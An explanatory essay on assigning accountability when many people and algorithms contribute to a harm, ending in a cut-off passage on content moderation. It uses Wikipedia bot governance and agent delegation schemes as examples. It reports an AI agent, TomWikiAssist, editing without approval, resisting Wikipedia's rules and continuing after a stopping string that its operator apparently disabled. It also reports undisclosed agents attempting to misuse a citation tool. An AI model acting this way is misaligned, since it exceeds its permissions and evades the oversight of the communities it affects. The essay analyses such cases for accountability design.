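# Assigning accountability when many people and algorithms act together

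## What accountability is and why many contributors make it hard to assign

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to others, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Courts, auditors, parliaments and professional bodies all work this way, and their procedures suit cases in which one identifiable person or firm did a specific thing. But many harms result from the actions of many people and many algorithms (procedures that a computer carries out), as when share prices collapse within minutes, a website removes thousands of lawful posts, or a group of AI programs books and pays for the wrong journeys. Someone must then work out who should answer for which part of the harm. Political scientists described this difficulty in government offices well before computers made it common.

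### Accountability and the kinds of responsibility

Bovens (2007) developed the definition above in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* while studying the institutions of the European Union. An actor, which may be a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an audit office, a minister or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers this last element the most important because the possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from simply providing information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress.

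Under this definition, accountability differs from transparency and control. A company that publishes its source code is transparent, but no particular forum has to examine the code, and the company need not face consequences if the code is bad. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders, which direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to justify it.

"Responsibility" is a looser word than "accountability". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the concept overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, role responsibility and causality. An everyday example helps distinguish them. Almond dust gets into flour at a mill. A bakery uses the flour in a cake it labels nut-free, and a customer with a nut allergy buys the cake and falls ill.

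Causal responsibility means having made a difference to an outcome, whether or not one did anything wrong. The mill, the baker who mixed the dough and the assistant who handed over the cake all have it. Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a position. The kitchen manager has to check incoming ingredients, whether or not anything goes wrong. Blame is a judgement that a party caused or allowed harm by failing to do something it could and should have done. The manager deserves blame if she skipped the check, but not if she ran every usual test and none detected the dust. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate or to pay a penalty. Where the law makes sellers pay for unsafe food regardless of fault, the bakery owes the customer money even if its staff did everything right. Accountability is an obligation to explain oneself to someone who can impose consequences. A food inspector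 can require the owner, who baked nothing, to explain how the kitchen works, and can close it if the explanation is poor.

### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is harder to trace in a government department than in a bakery, where an inspector could interview everyone in a morning. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a policy in so many ways that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The problem gets worse over time. Bovens describes an organisation's conduct as the interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Committee members inherit rules they did not write, add some of their own, and leave before anyone can see how badly the rules work.

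Bovens identifies four ways a forum can assign accountability when many people contributed to an outcome. It can treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that it doesn't have to search for individuals. It can summon the person at the top, as parliaments do with ministers. It can pick any member and make that person answer for the whole, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens considers the most morally adequate approach, although it requires the most evidence.

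Thompson had already favoured individual responsibility, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out the test in detail. A person is morally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission was a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test of causation is the but-for test, under which an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Officials can reply, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", and in a large organisation this is often true. Thompson objects that anyone who accepts this excuse from one official must accept it from the next, until nobody is responsible. The test therefore needs an amendment for overdetermination, where several actions were each enough to produce the outcome. An act still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had the other sufficient acts been absent.

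Ignorance also fails as a general excuse. An oil executive can be accountable without having foreseen which crew would skip which procedure, if the executive should have known that strong incentives to finish the well quickly made such mistakes probable.

Even so, Thompson concedes that individual responsibility has limits. After a major oil spill, an investigator can apportion blame to everyone who erred and still find that the damage exceeds the sum of what they did. Thompson proposes appointing overseers in advance, with the specific task of monitoring how the organisation is built and recommending changes. If they neglect this task, "we will know whom to blame". The overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know an organisation best usually depend on it. The proposal also provides someone to hold accountable only for disasters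 that happen after the overseers are appointed.

### Four barriers in software

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued that the problem also arises in computing and identified three further barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines all four barriers for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

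The first obstacle to accountability is the problem of "many hands", meaning that many people contribute to a system. In 1996 the contributors included managers, teams who wrote separate modules, and the makers of the hardware and of other software the product had to work with. Machine learning adds a long sequence of stages. One group frames the problem and selects the data, another chooses the type of model, a third trains many versions and keeps the one that scores best, and a fourth monitors it in use. Any of these groups may also start from a model that another company trained, which had many contributors of its own.

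The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Once a good debugging tool exists, an error that used to count as bad luck counts as negligence. Machine learning has had the opposite effect, making more errors count as unavoidable, because any statistical method makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy. When it misses a tumour, its developers can reply that they expected some misses.

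The third barrier is blaming the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. More recently, people have blamed mathematics in the same way. If the cancer detector errs no more often than its engineers promised, they can point to that guarantee as though the error rate were a fact of nature, even though people chose to accept it. They can also blame chance. Training one model twice on the same data, in a different order, can produce two detectors that perform differently, so a missed tumour then seems to be nobody's fault.

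The last barrier is ownership without liability. In the 1990s, software firms claimed strong property rights in their products but used their licences to disclaim responsibility for what the products did. Cooper and colleagues find that this pattern continues. Vendors now refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, and makers of partly automated machines blame users for misusing them.

The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often each barrier has allowed someone to avoid accountability. It does give one piece of evidence that the barriers can be overcome. Researchers attributed discriminatory predictions to unrepresentative data and began correcting for it, when they could have dismissed the predictions as a bug or a built-in property of the method.

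### Supply chains that nobody controls

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems in which several organisations each run a part and pass data to one another. Each organisation rents out its part as a service but keeps control of it, and there is "typically no one actor in overall control". Even a home thermostat may draw on a national weather service, which draws on thermometers that other people own. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue that Nissenbaum's account of many hands is out of date, because it mostly concerned people working inside one organisation, or for a vendor who assembled other firms' components and sold a finished product.

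Participants also cannot see the whole supply chain. A firm knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but not those further away, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. The chain can also change from one use to the next. A camera service that finds a face may pass the image to a recognition service, which may alert a third system, so the list of contributors is complete only after the outcome occurs. Legal roles can also fail to match actual control. European data protection law probably treats a small firm that rents an AI service as the party in charge of processing personal data, and the provider as its subordinate, although the provider built the model and dictates the contract.

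Many firms might belong to such chains. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 developers of large AI models, searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals, and because it records who does business with whom, it does not show which firms contributed to any one product's output.

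How far this defeats accountability is debatable. A review of Cobbe, Veale and Singh's paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes that it may be impossible to identify which firm, or even which combination of firms, caused a given output. Cobbe and colleagues are more moderate. They note that some firms in a chain supply only background services that do not affect the result, while others shape it heavily, and that sometimes a single organisation is still the right one to call to account. Cooper and colleagues likewise treat attribution, which means tracing an outcome to the parties and actions that produced it, as a solvable technical problem. The moderate view is better supported. Many parties control part of a chain even when nobody controls all of it, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes on that basis to divide responsibility according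 to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm.

### The responsibility gap

Accountability is also hard to assign when the contributors are few and well known but none of them had enough control. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences if a machine works as its maker specified, because the manual explained what to expect, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. This rule rests on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen otherwise. The rule fails for a machine that goes on learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and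 missing an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had altered its own settings in use, and a system that learns by trial and error must sometimes err. No operator chose it either. Holding people responsible for what they could not control would be unjust, and Matthias thinks that society will not give such machines up. He concludes that there is a responsibility gap, in which somebody seems answerable for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Other philosophers have disputed this conclusion.

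### Three patterns of harm

Sometimes a single faulty part causes the harm. In Matthias's example, a candle explodes while its owner is using it properly, so the manufacturer is responsible. A billing program that charges every customer ten times too much because of a misplaced decimal point is the same kind of case. An investigator has to find the faulty part, and repairing it stops the harm.

In other cases, a fault in one system spreads to others and gets worse. Cobbe and colleagues point out that if a face-recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, it passes that weakness on to every application that relies on it. Firms using the service may not notice until their own products behave oddly, and may then be unable to tell where the problem began. An investigator needs to know both who made the error and who could have caught it.

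Accountability is hardest to assign when harm comes from the interaction of parts that each met their specification. Suppose two booksellers own the only copies of an old textbook. One sets its pricing program to stay 2 per cent below the rival. The other, which has better customer reviews, sets its program to charge 30 per cent above the rival. Each round of updates multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.30, or 1.274, and after twenty rounds a £20 book costs more than £2,500. Both programs followed their owners' instructions. But a market is supposed to bring books and buyers together, so the outcome is still misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by a whole system that runs against the purposes or rules it exists to serve. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, raised the possibility that an entire stock market could fail in the same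 way.

The line between a faulty part and a harmful interaction depends on what one thinks the specification should have contained. Someone could fairly argue that any pricing program without an upper limit is defective, in which case both programs in the textbook example were faulty. Testing each program separately will not settle this, because the answer depends on what the sellers owed to other people when they wrote their instructions.

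### AI agents and the order of the work

An AI agent is a program built on a language model, which is software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. The agent plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term "principal" comes from the study of delegation, in which parliament is the principal and a minister is its agent. Bovens observes that the principal in such a relationship often serves as the forum. With AI agents, the principal more often has to give explanations to customers and regulators.

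A travel company might use an orchestrator that assigns flights to one agent, hotels to another and payment to a third. If the payment agent confuses two currencies, one part is faulty. If the flight agent misreads a date and the hotel agent then books a room for the same wrong week, a small error has grown. If the flight and payment agents are both instructed to retry whenever a confirmation is slow, the customer may end up with two tickets although each agent followed its instructions. Holding the orchestrator to account would not help the customer in any of these cases. It can generate text that reads like an explanation, but it has no money, licence or job to lose. The company has money, a licence and jobs at stake, and the supplier of the language model may have to answer for its own part.

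*Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a description by Olsen (2015) of what accountability involves: establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and sanctioning. Most of this happens after the event. Thompson's argument for overseers is a reason to begin earlier, and a harm that nobody notices never reaches a forum. For a system like the travel company's, the work consists of seven tasks, in this order:

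1. Name the person or organisation who answers for each part, before anything goes wrong.
2. Detect the harm, including harm that no single part shows.
3. Reconstruct the events from an audit trail, a record of who did what and when.
4. Measure how much difference each party's actions made to the outcome.
5. Judge who deserves blame, by asking what duty each party held at the time and whether it breached that duty.
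6. Make the appropriate parties liable for compensation or penalties.
7. Correct the system, which includes stopping the harm, undoing what people can still undo and preventing a repeat.

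## Naming who answers for each program: Wikipedia bots and AI agents

The English Wikipedia has let programs edit its pages since 2002. Anyone who wants to run one must first get permission and attach their own account name to whatever the program does. Volunteers manage this procedure, which is much older than AI agents. Each approved program has a person who answers for it before it starts regular work, which is what an investigator most wants to find already in place.

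### How a bot gets permission

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy defines bots as programs that generally make changes automatically, without needing further human decisions once they are running. Bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can do a lot of damage. The community therefore asks operators to show that a bot is harmless and useful before running it.

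The operator first files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, whether it runs by itself or with a person's help, and how often and how fast it will edit. The request should link to discussions in which other editors supported the task, and the operator should be an editor in good standing who has done similar work. This written description gives everyone the same standard for judging the bot later. If a bot approved to add dates to maintenance tags starts deleting the tags, nobody has to debate whether deletion was a sensible reading of its purpose.

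The Bot Approvals Group then reviews the request. Its members need technical skill, experience of the site and the community's approval. Other editors can comment and ask questions. The group considers both whether the code works and whether people want the task done, because agreements made by a few people on a little-read page have often caused disputes when the wider community noticed. Closed requests are archived, so after an accident anyone can look up who approved the bot, what objections people raised and how the operator replied. This lets people question the reviewers' conduct as well as the operator's.

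Most bots next make a short run of trial edits, slowly enough for people to check them. The operator has to review these edits and repair any mistakes, and the group can extend the trial until it is satisfied. The trial also provides evidence of which problems the operator could have foreseen. If a bot mangles tables during the trial and again a year later, its operator can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

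The policy is strict about tasks that depend on context. For instance, an unsupervised bot normally may not correct spelling, because an apparent mistake may be part of a quotation. The community can make an exception by accepting a rate of false alarms in advance, as it may for bots that undo vandalism. The operator then has to answer for anything worse. Cooper and colleagues complained that developers of statistical systems treat their error rates as inevitable, but on Wikipedia the people affected by the errors can decide what rate to accept.

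An approved bot edits from its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of the name. Wikipedia keeps the past versions of each page and the name of the account that saved each one, so a separate account produces a list of everything the bot did, without its owner's edits mixed in. Some bots also take instructions from other editors. These bots must publicly disclose who directed each edit, usually in the short summary attached to it, and must have verified that person's identity in a way that is hard to fake. However, a "bot" flag on the account hides its edits from the default list of recent changes, so people watching that list for damage will miss them.

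A Wikipedia bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's account. Operators are responsible for everything the bot contributes and for any repairs, and they must answer questions promptly and politely on Wikipedia. An email address or a page on another site can supplement this but cannot replace it. Operators should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot, so the explanation has to come from a person. Most operators use pseudonyms. This is enough for Wikipedia to hold them accountable because its penalties are all internal, and an operator who behaves badly can lose the bot, the account and a reputation that took years to build. A pseudonym would be much less useful to someone seeking compensation in court.

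Finally, any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval, without having to show that it did any harm. One editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, because driving without one is an offence however well you drive, and having one does not entitle you to speed. A block stops the edits without anyone needing to find the bug or reach the operator's computer. Approval also expires if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. Without that rule, Wikipedia would gradually collect programs whose owners had left, like the orphaned decisions that Bovens found in public offices.

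### Do approved bots fight each other?

Each bot is reviewed separately, so two approved bots could still work against each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined this possibility using the edit histories of 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. They counted reverts, which are edits that restore a page to an exact earlier version, and recorded which account had reverted which. Software can find reverts by comparing versions, so nobody has to read the text.

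On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the ten years, while the average human reverted other humans about three times. The average for bots was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. In 2009 and 2010, two bots, Xqbot and Darknessbot, undid each other's edits on more than 3,600 articles. Humans often reverted one another within minutes, whereas bots typically took about a month. Most reverts between bots came from programs that maintained links between articles on the same subject in different languages. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even simple bots built to be helpful can get into fruitless conflicts that last for years, partly because nobody coordinated them across the language editions.

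The gap between 105 and three is less alarming than it looks, because an average per account mostly reflects how busy the accounts are, and bots make far more edits than people do. With hypothetical totals of 100,000 edits for a bot and 100 for a person, 105 reverts of other bots would be about 0.1% of the bot's edits, and three reverts would be 3% of the person's.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the count, extended it past 2010, and tried to find out what the reverts were for. They read samples of the edits alongside edit summaries, discussion pages and the documents describing each bot's task. They then identified phrases in the summaries that marked each kind of work, and used them to sort all the reverts by computer. They also measured how long each revert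 took and how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same page. The overwhelming majority of supposed fights were "routine, productive, even collaborative work", and real conflicts were rare.

Routine maintenance by bots can look like conflict. Wikipedia uses redirects, which send a reader who types one title to the article under another. Suppose "Soccer in Perth" redirects to "Football in Perth", and editors rename that article "Association football in Perth". A bot updates the redirect. Six months later the editors restore the old title, and another bot updates the redirect again. The redirect page is now identical to an earlier version, so the count includes this as one bot reverting another. Yet both bots did what their operators and everyone else wanted, which was to keep the redirect working after people changed the article's title.

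The links between languages produced the same effect on a much larger scale. Around 2013 Wikipedia moved these links out of individual articles and into Wikidata, a shared database. Bots then removed the old links, which other bots had added years before, and many of the removals restored an earlier version of the page. Counting each of those edits as a conflict would make this planned migration look like a huge dispute between bots.

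A revert shows that a text was returned to an earlier version, but the text alone doesn't show whether two bots had incompatible aims, which a conflict requires. Better evidence of conflict would be the same two bots repeatedly undoing each other's edits on one page when nothing else had changed between those edits. The month-long gaps that Tsvetkova and colleagues measured are compatible with slow conflict, but also with bots that visit each page occasionally to clean up after human decisions.

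Geiger and Halfaker make the better case about what most of the reverts meant, but it was still reasonable to ask whether separately approved bots could work against each other, and some did. The approval procedure also helped their study. They could distinguish upkeep from conflict because operators had publicly described their bots' tasks and the bots had left informative edit summaries, as the policy requires. If the edits had been anonymous and the bots' purposes unstated, Geiger and Halfaker would have had little beyond the raw count of reverts.

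### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent using the account TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting without approval, and created several new ones. A post on the agent's blog, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, named three of the articles: "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". The fullest account of what followed is *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a long-running blog about Wikipedia.

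Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of AI-generated text and flagged it on 6 March. According to the news site ForkLog, an editor called SecretSpectre noticed and contacted the account, which replied that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, a language model made by the company Anthropic, through OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model act without step-by-step instructions. A statement then appeared on its user page with the words "I take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing".

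One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude and make it stop. The agent went quiet, and another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account. ForkLog reported that the block was based on the old rule against unregistered bots, and Gizmodo reported that it was an indefinite block for running unapproved bot scripts. The account had been blocked by 12 March, when a post on the agent's blog acknowledged that the block was in line with Wikipedia's rules. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, described it as the first time Wikipedia editors had blocked an account run by a self-proclaimed AI agent.

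Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own discussion page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked there what the agent was for, and the next day a long answer appeared that included the full name of its supposed operator. An editor posted the stopping string again, but this time it failed. The agent posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment and objecting to questions about who ran it. Administrators then blocked it from the discussion page too. The editor named in the complaint checked the public change history of the agent's code on GitHub, a software-sharing site, and found evidence that the operator had altered the code between the two attempts to stop the agent.

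The operator was Bryan Jacobs, a chief technology officer in Silicon Valley, according to Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy*, which summarises his interview with the journalism publication Nieman Lab. Jacobs did not think the episode was a big deal and believed the community was ignoring new tools. Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) quotes him as surprised by "how upset some people got".

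The agent had argued that the bot policy should not apply to it because an AI agent is more than a bot. Some human editors also doubted that the old rules were enough, but for a different reason. The Wikipedian reports that editors in a long discussion disagreed about whether the ban on "bot-like editing" covered agents, since an agent can edit at a human pace. The policy is fairly clear on this, because it defines a bot by whether a person still has to make the decisions, and high speed is only one of its reasons for caution. TomWikiAssist therefore needed approval however slowly it worked. The sceptics were right about detection, though, since patrollers caught the agent by its prose style, and an agent that wrote less recognisably might have continued for much longer.

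Because of the rule against unapproved automation, editors also didn't need to settle what the account really was. Some suspected that a person was pretending to be an AI agent, but one of them pointed out that they would deal with a hoax and a real agent in the same way. An administrator could stop further edits without proving that the articles were bad or finding out who had made the decisions.

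Finding someone to answer for the edits was harder. The statement about taking responsibility came from a program, which could suffer no consequences, and its operator could have opened another account. Editors also couldn't rely on the name it gave, because a language model can invent one. Even a correct name caused them a problem, because Wikipedia strictly forbids editors to reveal one another's real identities. The bot procedure avoids this by having the operator come forward first, from an account that the operator controls. A person who claims a program in this way has accepted a duty, which can't be inferred from a name the program generates.

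The GitHub evidence is more useful here than anything the agent wrote. If the operator did change the code so that the stopping string no longer worked, a person was still making decisions about the agent after Wikipedia had blocked it. The agent's apparent independence would be a poor excuse for that change.

### The rule on AI-written text

When TomWikiAssist was editing, Wikipedia already had a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Willison (2025), a software developer with a widely read blog, recorded its wording and its adoption on 24 November 2025. In March 2026 editors replaced it with a stricter rule against using language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still use them to suggest changes to their own writing, provided that they check the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use them to translate articles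 from other language editions, subject to further guidelines.

Lebleu, who had blocked the agent, also proposed the rule. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. 404 Media reported a vote of 40 to 2, a figure that Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, repeats. Lebleu told Adair that an agent running all day can disrupt the site on a much larger scale than a person can, even a person using a language model. Beutler Ink notes that the TomWikiAssist case was not the reason for the rule. The debate about AI agents had begun in mid-February, before the account appeared.

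The text rule restricts what anyone may add to an article, by whatever means, while the bot policy requires someone to answer for an automated account, even one that writes no prose and only sorts pages into categories. The text rule is hard to enforce because some people write like language models. Information Age quotes a provision that editors need more than stylistic signs before they impose sanctions, and should consider whether the text meets the site's content rules. Editors don't face this difficulty with an unregistered account that admits to being automated.

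On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had made AI-generated edits to various articles, ignored warnings, and connected through residential proxies, which hide the origin of traffic by routing it through ordinary home connections. According to The Wikipedian, the account went silent and administrators blocked it. No operator came forward. Registration identifies only the people who are willing to register, and its main benefit in dealing with everyone else is that failing to register is itself a breach.

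### Approving an AI agent

A company could copy much of this procedure for its own agents. The travel company described earlier would have to say what its hotel agent is for, have someone other than the agent's developer review it, test it, give it a separate account on each service it uses, and name a manager who can explain its actions and switch it off. Three differences between company agents and Wikipedia bots complicate this.

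People use AI agents because they can take on broader tasks than traditional bots. A strict reading of Wikipedia's rule on context-sensitive changes would exclude nearly everything a language model is good for. A workable alternative is to divide the agent's actions by what could go wrong. The company might let the hotel agent search and compare prices freely, accept a stated error rate for bookings that customers can cancel for free, and require a person's approval for anything non-refundable. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software around a language model can enforce such approval points.

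Trials also have to be longer. A bot that follows fixed rules will usually do the same thing each time it gets the same page. Language models are less consistent, and small changes in the wording of a request can alter what they do. If an agent makes a mistake with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance that it completes n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that errs 6 per cent of the time has a 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 per cent, chance of completing 50 clean trials, so 50 clean trials do not safely rule out an error rate just below 6 per cent. Ruling out error rates above 1 per cent with similar confidence takes about 300 clean trials, and even then the result applies only to conditions like those the company tested.

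The last difference is that an agent can change while its task stays the same. Wikipedia's operators can make small fixes freely, but should discuss larger changes first, and completely new tasks usually need a new request. An AI agent's supplier may replace the underlying language model, and the company may then have a program that behaves differently under an approval that still looks valid. A sensible approval would specify the model version and require at least a new trial when it changes.

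### Identifiers for agents

On Wikipedia, one account usually corresponds to one program, but a company may run thousands of copies of an agent at once, each with different instructions, and stop each one after a few minutes. Saying "the hotel agent did it" then doesn't identify which copy acted. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance an identifier, with information attached that other parties can look up. The travel company's record might look like this.

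| Field | Entry for one hotel agent | Use after something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Hotel agent 20417 | Separates its actions from those of other copies |
| Operator | Travel company, bookings manager | Shows who must explain and repair |
| Model | Supplier, model name and version | Shows whether an update came before the fault |
| Task | Reserve hotel rooms | Shows whether the agent went beyond its task |
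| Parent | Orchestrator 20415 | Leads back to the agent that assigned the work |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | Exposes any later use |

A name typed into a form is easy to copy, so the record needs protection against forgery, which a digital signature provides. The operator computes a signature for the record using a private key, which is a secret number. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce a new one. A hotel that receives a booking can then verify that the holder of the travel company's key issued this identifier and that nobody has altered the record since.

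### Passing on authority without increasing it

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether it was allowed to. When an orchestrator creates other agents and hands work to them, the basic rule is that a sub-agent should receive no more authority than its parent has. If the orchestrator may book flights and hotels for up to £1,500 until Friday, it may let a sub-agent book hotels for up to £600 until this evening. It may not let the sub-agent hire a car, spend £2,000 or continue into next week.

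Software can enforce this rule without asking the original issuer each time. Birgisson and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed a credential whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a code s₀ = H(K, serial number), where H is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. To add the restriction "hotels only", the orchestrator calculates s₁ = H(s₀, "hotels only"). It gives the sub-agent the serial number, the restriction and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself. The sub-agent can add its own restriction the same way, producing s₂, but it cannot drop "hotels only" because it cannot work out s₀ from s₁. When the credential comes back, the issuer repeats the steps from K and checks that the final code matches.

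Limiting what each sub-agent can spend does not keep their total within the orchestrator's budget. If the orchestrator has £1,500 and gives the flight agent a limit of £1,000 and the hotel agent a limit of £800, the two agents can spend £1,800 between them. Separate limits also allow duplicate tickets. The company needs a shared running total that every agent must check before it pays. The check and the payment have to happen as one step, or both agents can read the same balance before either has spent anything.

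Macaroons are also weak evidence in a dispute, because the issuer needs the secret key to check a credential, and anyone with that key could have made the credential. A hotel that issued one could not use it to convince a court that the travel company had added a particular restriction. Signatures made with private keys are better evidence because the checker never holds the signer's private key.

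*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One token identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The person signs a third, the delegation token, which links the two and sets out what the agent may do. Wikipedia's policy already recommends OAuth when one editor directs another's bot, so that the edit appears under the account of the person who asked for it.

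To check a disputed booking, an investigator would start with the agent that made it and trace the delegations back. Each delegation should have a valid signature, an expiry date that had not passed, and limits no wider than those of the delegation it came from. The chain should end with a person or an organisation. If a delegation grants more authority than the one it came from, the investigator has found where the error occurred, and often who configured it.

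Even a perfect chain proves only that someone used a particular key, and that person may have stolen it. The customer may have clicked "approve" without understanding the limits. An agent can also do harm while acting within its authority, as when the hotel agent relies on the flight agent's wrong date. Signed logs of the messages between agents can help with that kind of error, but a delegation token records only the permission to book.

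### What an owner's name is worth in three settings

These tools depend on who can require their use. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government. They divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that the agents can be assumed to share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

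An insurer that processes claims with its own agents is in the singular tier. Naming an owner for each agent can achieve a great deal here, because the insurer can require an identifier for every agent, inspect all the records, change the instructions and shut everything down, and it can give the named owner the power to do the same. Customers need only the insurer's name, since the insurer is responsible for its internal arrangements. But a list of owners is not enough to identify which combination of agents caused a loss, and a named owner may lack real control. The insurer also depends on outside suppliers for its language models, so it does not govern every component even if it governs every agent.

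Wikipedia's bots fit the federated tier fairly well because many people run them on their own computers and all accept one set of rules. Knowing the operator's name lets the community ask for an explanation, demand repairs and withdraw permission, but not change the program. When editors posted the stopping string to TomWikiAssist, they were trying to control a system that belonged to somebody else, and apparently a change to the code was enough to make the string ineffective. Blocking the account worked because Wikipedia controlled the account.

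Companies in a federation may also have reasons to work against one another. A hotel-booking marketplace can require every member to name an owner for each agent, but the owner of an agent that quietly overcharges may be content with that. Naming an owner helps only if the marketplace can require truthful answers as a condition of membership and remove members who refuse to give them.

Federations also need a common format so that one company can interpret identifiers issued by another. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. That month its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for AI agents. The paper proposes work but sets no requirements. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces on which the controls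 in their report depend. A company that writes identity requirements into its contracts therefore has to choose among existing login and signature protocols and get its partners to agree.

In the open tier, an agent's owner may be unnamed or falsely named, and even a correctly named owner may owe the person asking no explanation. After Wikipedia blocked TomWikiAssist, it kept publishing on a blog and on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Wikipedia's administrators had no authority over either. A website can partly protect itself by accepting only agents that carry a signed identifier from an issuer it trusts. Agents that pose as people get around this check, and requiring every visitor to provide identification would remove the anonymity that many human contributors rely on. As a compromise, the issuer could keep the operator's legal name confidential unless a court orders its disclosure,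 but the issuer must then be trustworthy and within the court's jurisdiction.

Even a large, well-known operator can be hard to identify if it has not declared its agents. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into incidents from earlier that year (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). The foundation attributed a series of edits to OpenAI's agents. Nobody had disclosed these edits or submitted them for approval, and some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking service that the foundation hosts. Another group of agents left notes about their tasks there, and the foundation could say only that OpenAI "likely" operated them. An approved bot's user page would have shown the operator's name from the start.

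## Detecting harm that no single part shows: content moderation and teams of AI agents

A named operator can explain what a program did only after someone notices that something went wrong. Noticing can be hard. When the travel company bought duplicate tickets, each purchase record looked normal, and the mistake appeared only when somebody counted tickets per traveller. Social media companies have had this problem for years, because several people and programs contribute to each decision to remove a post. European law now makes the companies publish data about those decisions, so outsiders can examine how visible the harm is in the data.

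### The path of one post

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an injured protester with the caption "This is what the police did". The company's policy writers have already influenced what happens to the post, for example by banning images that glorify violence while allowing images that condemn it. They know the rule's purpose but will never see this post.

A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, gives the photograph a score. The company removes posts that score above a threshold. The classifier can use the image, the caption and perhaps the account's history. It has no information about whether past removals were correct unless someone feeds appeal results back into it.

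Other software compares the photograph with a bank of images that reviewers have already judged. It converts each image into a string of data called a hash and looks for a match. A match triggers the action the company chose for that bank, such as deleting the post or covering it with a warning. Because the hash comes from the image alone, the software matches the same picture whether it appears in a newspaper's critical report or a gang's boast.

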